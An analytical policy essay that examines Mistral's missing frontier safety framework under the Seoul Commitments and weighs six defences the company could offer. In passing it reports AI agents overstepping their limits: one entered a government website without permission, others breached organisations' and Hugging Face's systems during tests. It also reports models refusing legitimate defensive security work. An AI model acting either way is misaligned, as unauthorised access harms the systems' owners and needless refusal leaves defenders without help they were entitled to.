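He made his best-known charge in a CNBC interview on 29 September 2026, saying that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He argued that AI agents with many tools do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain and monitor them, and added that Mistral gives its business customers such monitoring. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the interview because it fell short of the company's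 safety standards. The paper adds that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission earlier that month, and that in July Anthropic had described three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests.

Mensch has a point about these incidents, because poor containment is a practical failing and talk of distant catastrophe can distract from it. But the public knows about the July cases because Anthropic described them, and a safety framework should make it possible to cancel a release on safety grounds. A careful company also has more reason to publish its own rules if its rivals are negligent.

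The Future of Life Institute concluded in July that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk, and sometimes dismisses it, without offering a strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. That is accurate about extreme risks but less fair to Mensch's views as a whole. He worries about manipulated elections, and he told the deputies that job losses, competition for electricity and a growing trade deficit made for a fairly explosive situation.

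Mistral could hold these views and still write a framework. The Commitments let each company choose which severe risks to cover, so Mensch could have put mass political manipulation first. If he is right that the catastrophic risks are science fiction, Mistral's models would stay far below any thresholds for them, and adopting those thresholds would require little of the company beyond testing.

### Six possible defences

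Mistral has not defended the omission, so the arguments below are ones it has made about other things or could make. No one else appears to have made them on its behalf.

| Defence | Has Mistral made it? |
|---|---|
| Its models were not frontier models | No, available in principle |
| The pledge was voluntary and open to revision | No, available in principle |
| Open weights put risk management in users' hands and help defenders | Yes, as a general case for open models |
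| EU law has replaced the pledge | No, available in principle |
| Disclosure would reveal sensitive information | No, available in principle |
| Other signatories also failed | Partly: Mensch accuses rivals of negligence, but not over frameworks |

### "Our models were not at the frontier"

The Commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and in February 2025 Mistral could fairly say that it had none. A month before the deadline, Rojas (2025) asked in *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes* whether the company could compete with the American giants. OpenAI and DeepSeek had already released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while Mistral didn't release its first until June 2025. On this view, Mistral had nothing to demonstrate because it had no frontier model.

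However, the commitment to publish by the Paris summit doesn't depend on having such a model. Mistral signed a text about "their frontier AI models" a few months after Mensch said at Davos that its models were practically at the cutting edge. Cohere and Naver, neither obviously ahead of Mistral, published frameworks. Mistral could have published a page saying that its models were below the frontier and explaining how it would know when that changed.

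By October 2026 the company was describing itself very differently. Mistral announced Large 4 under the heading "Frontier performance" and called it one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity, citing a top-five place on an independent index of how well models find and fix flaws. Two days later, Mensch said on France Inter that Mistral was only a few months behind the American giants (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). Later that month he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026).

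Large 4 still trails the best closed models overall. Nolan reports that it scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so a strict reader could still place it outside the definition. But the danger of a cyberattack depends mainly on cyber ability, where Mistral claims to be near the top. Mensch had told the deputies in May that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability credited to Anthropic's Mythos. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown where to look. Still, having made this claim, Mistral can hardly argue that its models are too weak to need a threshold.

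This was Mistral's best defence in February 2025, and it has weakened with every model since.

### "The pledge was voluntary and could change"

Both premises are true. By the deadline, governments had also largely turned from severe risks to other subjects.

The promise still counts even though it was voluntary, and governments announced it as an achievement. Mistral should also explain any change of approach publicly, and it has not done so. The deadline was prominent enough that the law firm Freshfields, summarising the terms before the Paris summit, included it in its list of what the companies had agreed: each would publish its thresholds by that meeting.

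The defence is also awkward for Mensch, who told the deputies that regulation favours big companies because only they can absorb the cost. The usual alternative is for companies to make voluntary promises and keep them. If "voluntary" means that a company may quietly drop its promise, the case for binding rules gets stronger.

### "Open weights leave the risk to users, and help defenders"

Mistral has argued this for years, but has never given it as a reason for having no framework. On 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul pledge, Mensch told a French Senate committee that Mistral lets developers and users build "the values they choose" into its models, according to edited extracts in French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*. The company says Large 4 lets organisations do advanced security work "under their own policies".

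There is good evidence for the claim about defenders, who can't wait for a supplier to relax its filters during an attack. During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan recounts that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it looked too much like hacking, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

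The claim about users is weaker. A bank that runs Large 4 can monitor its agents and set its own rules, but a criminal can also run the model and set different rules. The Commitments also make no exception for open weights, and Meta, which was releasing open-weight models at the time, published a framework before the Paris summit.

Pierre Stock of Mistral told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant to reassure customers who fear losing a service they depend on. But it is also impossible to cut off attackers, which strengthens the case for setting thresholds before release.

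To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has a one in twenty chance of causing €10 million of harm a month, and its developer would need a month to notice. If the developer hosts the model, it can then withdraw the model, so the expected harm is one twentieth of €10 million, or €500,000. If the weights are public and attackers keep using them for two years, the expected harm is 24 times that, or €12 million. Another month of testing delays the benefits equally in both cases, but it could prevent far more harm when the weights are public.

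The extra testing helps only if the company has already decided which result would stop the release. For open weights, that threshold should also include a safety margin, since users will keep finding ways to get more out of the model after release. Mistral could still release open models under a framework, and could count the benefits to defenders when deciding whether a particular model is safe enough.

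### "EU law has taken over"

A single legal regime would be simpler than many overlapping promises. Mensch complained to the deputies that European rules on privacy, copyright and AI overlap but are not fully consistent. He also said that a company cannot claim the legitimacy to define its own ethical framework, so Mistral works within one that has democratic legitimacy. This could be the best argument for this defence. He was talking about military uses of AI, but the same argument could apply to a pledge under which companies choose their own thresholds.

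The EU Code of Practice can't explain why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, because it appeared in July 2025, five months later. Under the Code, signatories with the most capable models still define their own risk tiers. If Mistral has no model in that class, the Code hasn't replaced its Seoul commitment. If it does have one, it could publish an edited version of the document it must give the EU.

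Some of Mistral's competitors have responded to the law by publishing more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### "We would have to reveal sensitive information"

Mistral is reticent about some things. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM gave it a zero on disclosing which web crawler, if any, collects its training data and how websites can opt out. Similar reticence about safety tests would be reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers break into a network could help others do the same.

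That justifies leaving out some details, which the Commitments allow, but not the whole document. Twelve companies have published frameworks despite having secrets of their own. Mistral has advertised that Large 4 outscores every other model at reproducing and patching a real software vulnerability. That would tell an attacker choosing a model more than the score at which Mistral would have withheld it.

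### "Others failed too"

Mistral was one of six of the sixteen original signatories without a full framework in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, some of them because competitors might not pause too. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

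Mistral could use this to make a stronger argument than a simple appeal to numbers. If companies rewrite their frameworks as soon as the rules start to constrain them, the frameworks give the public false reassurance, and it may be more honest not to publish one. But to refuse honestly, Mistral would have to say that it was refusing. Instead it has stayed on the list of signatories and, in November 2026, signed the Paris Call, which praises the Seoul commitments.

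Outsiders could also see the leaders retreat because they could compare the new text with an earlier one. Mistral never published a threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell if it weakened one. If companies drop their pledges because competitors won't hold back, each competitor without a threshold adds to the pressure to drop them. Mistral had no plans in September to slow its development of advanced models, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026).

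### What the omission has cost Mistral

The lack of a framework has done Mistral little visible harm. There is no public sign that the company has lost a contract over it, although a customer who left for this reason might not say so. In May, Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that public bodies accounted for roughly 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue, half of that from France. He named the armed forces ministry, the national employment service and the government of Luxembourg among its customers. The deputies asked how Mistral could stay independent and whether Americans might buy it.

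Investors don't seem to have minded the missing framework either. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, in a round led by Samsung, whose electronics company also signed the Commitments. Stock says customers in regulated industries ask most for business continuity, meaning a model that nobody can take away from them. An open-weight model provides that whether or not its developer has a safety framework.

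The clearest harm has been to Mistral's reputation. The Future of Life Institute made the company's last place one of its main findings, under the label "European dissonance", because Europe leads on AI safety regulation while its top AI company came last. Most of Mistral's low grade was due to factors other than the missing framework, and the grade did not stop the company from signing the Paris Call four months later.

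Lacking a safety framework could become much more damaging to Mistral if someone used one of its models in a serious attack. The company would have to justify its decision to release the weights, and it could not point to a published safety threshold that the model had met.
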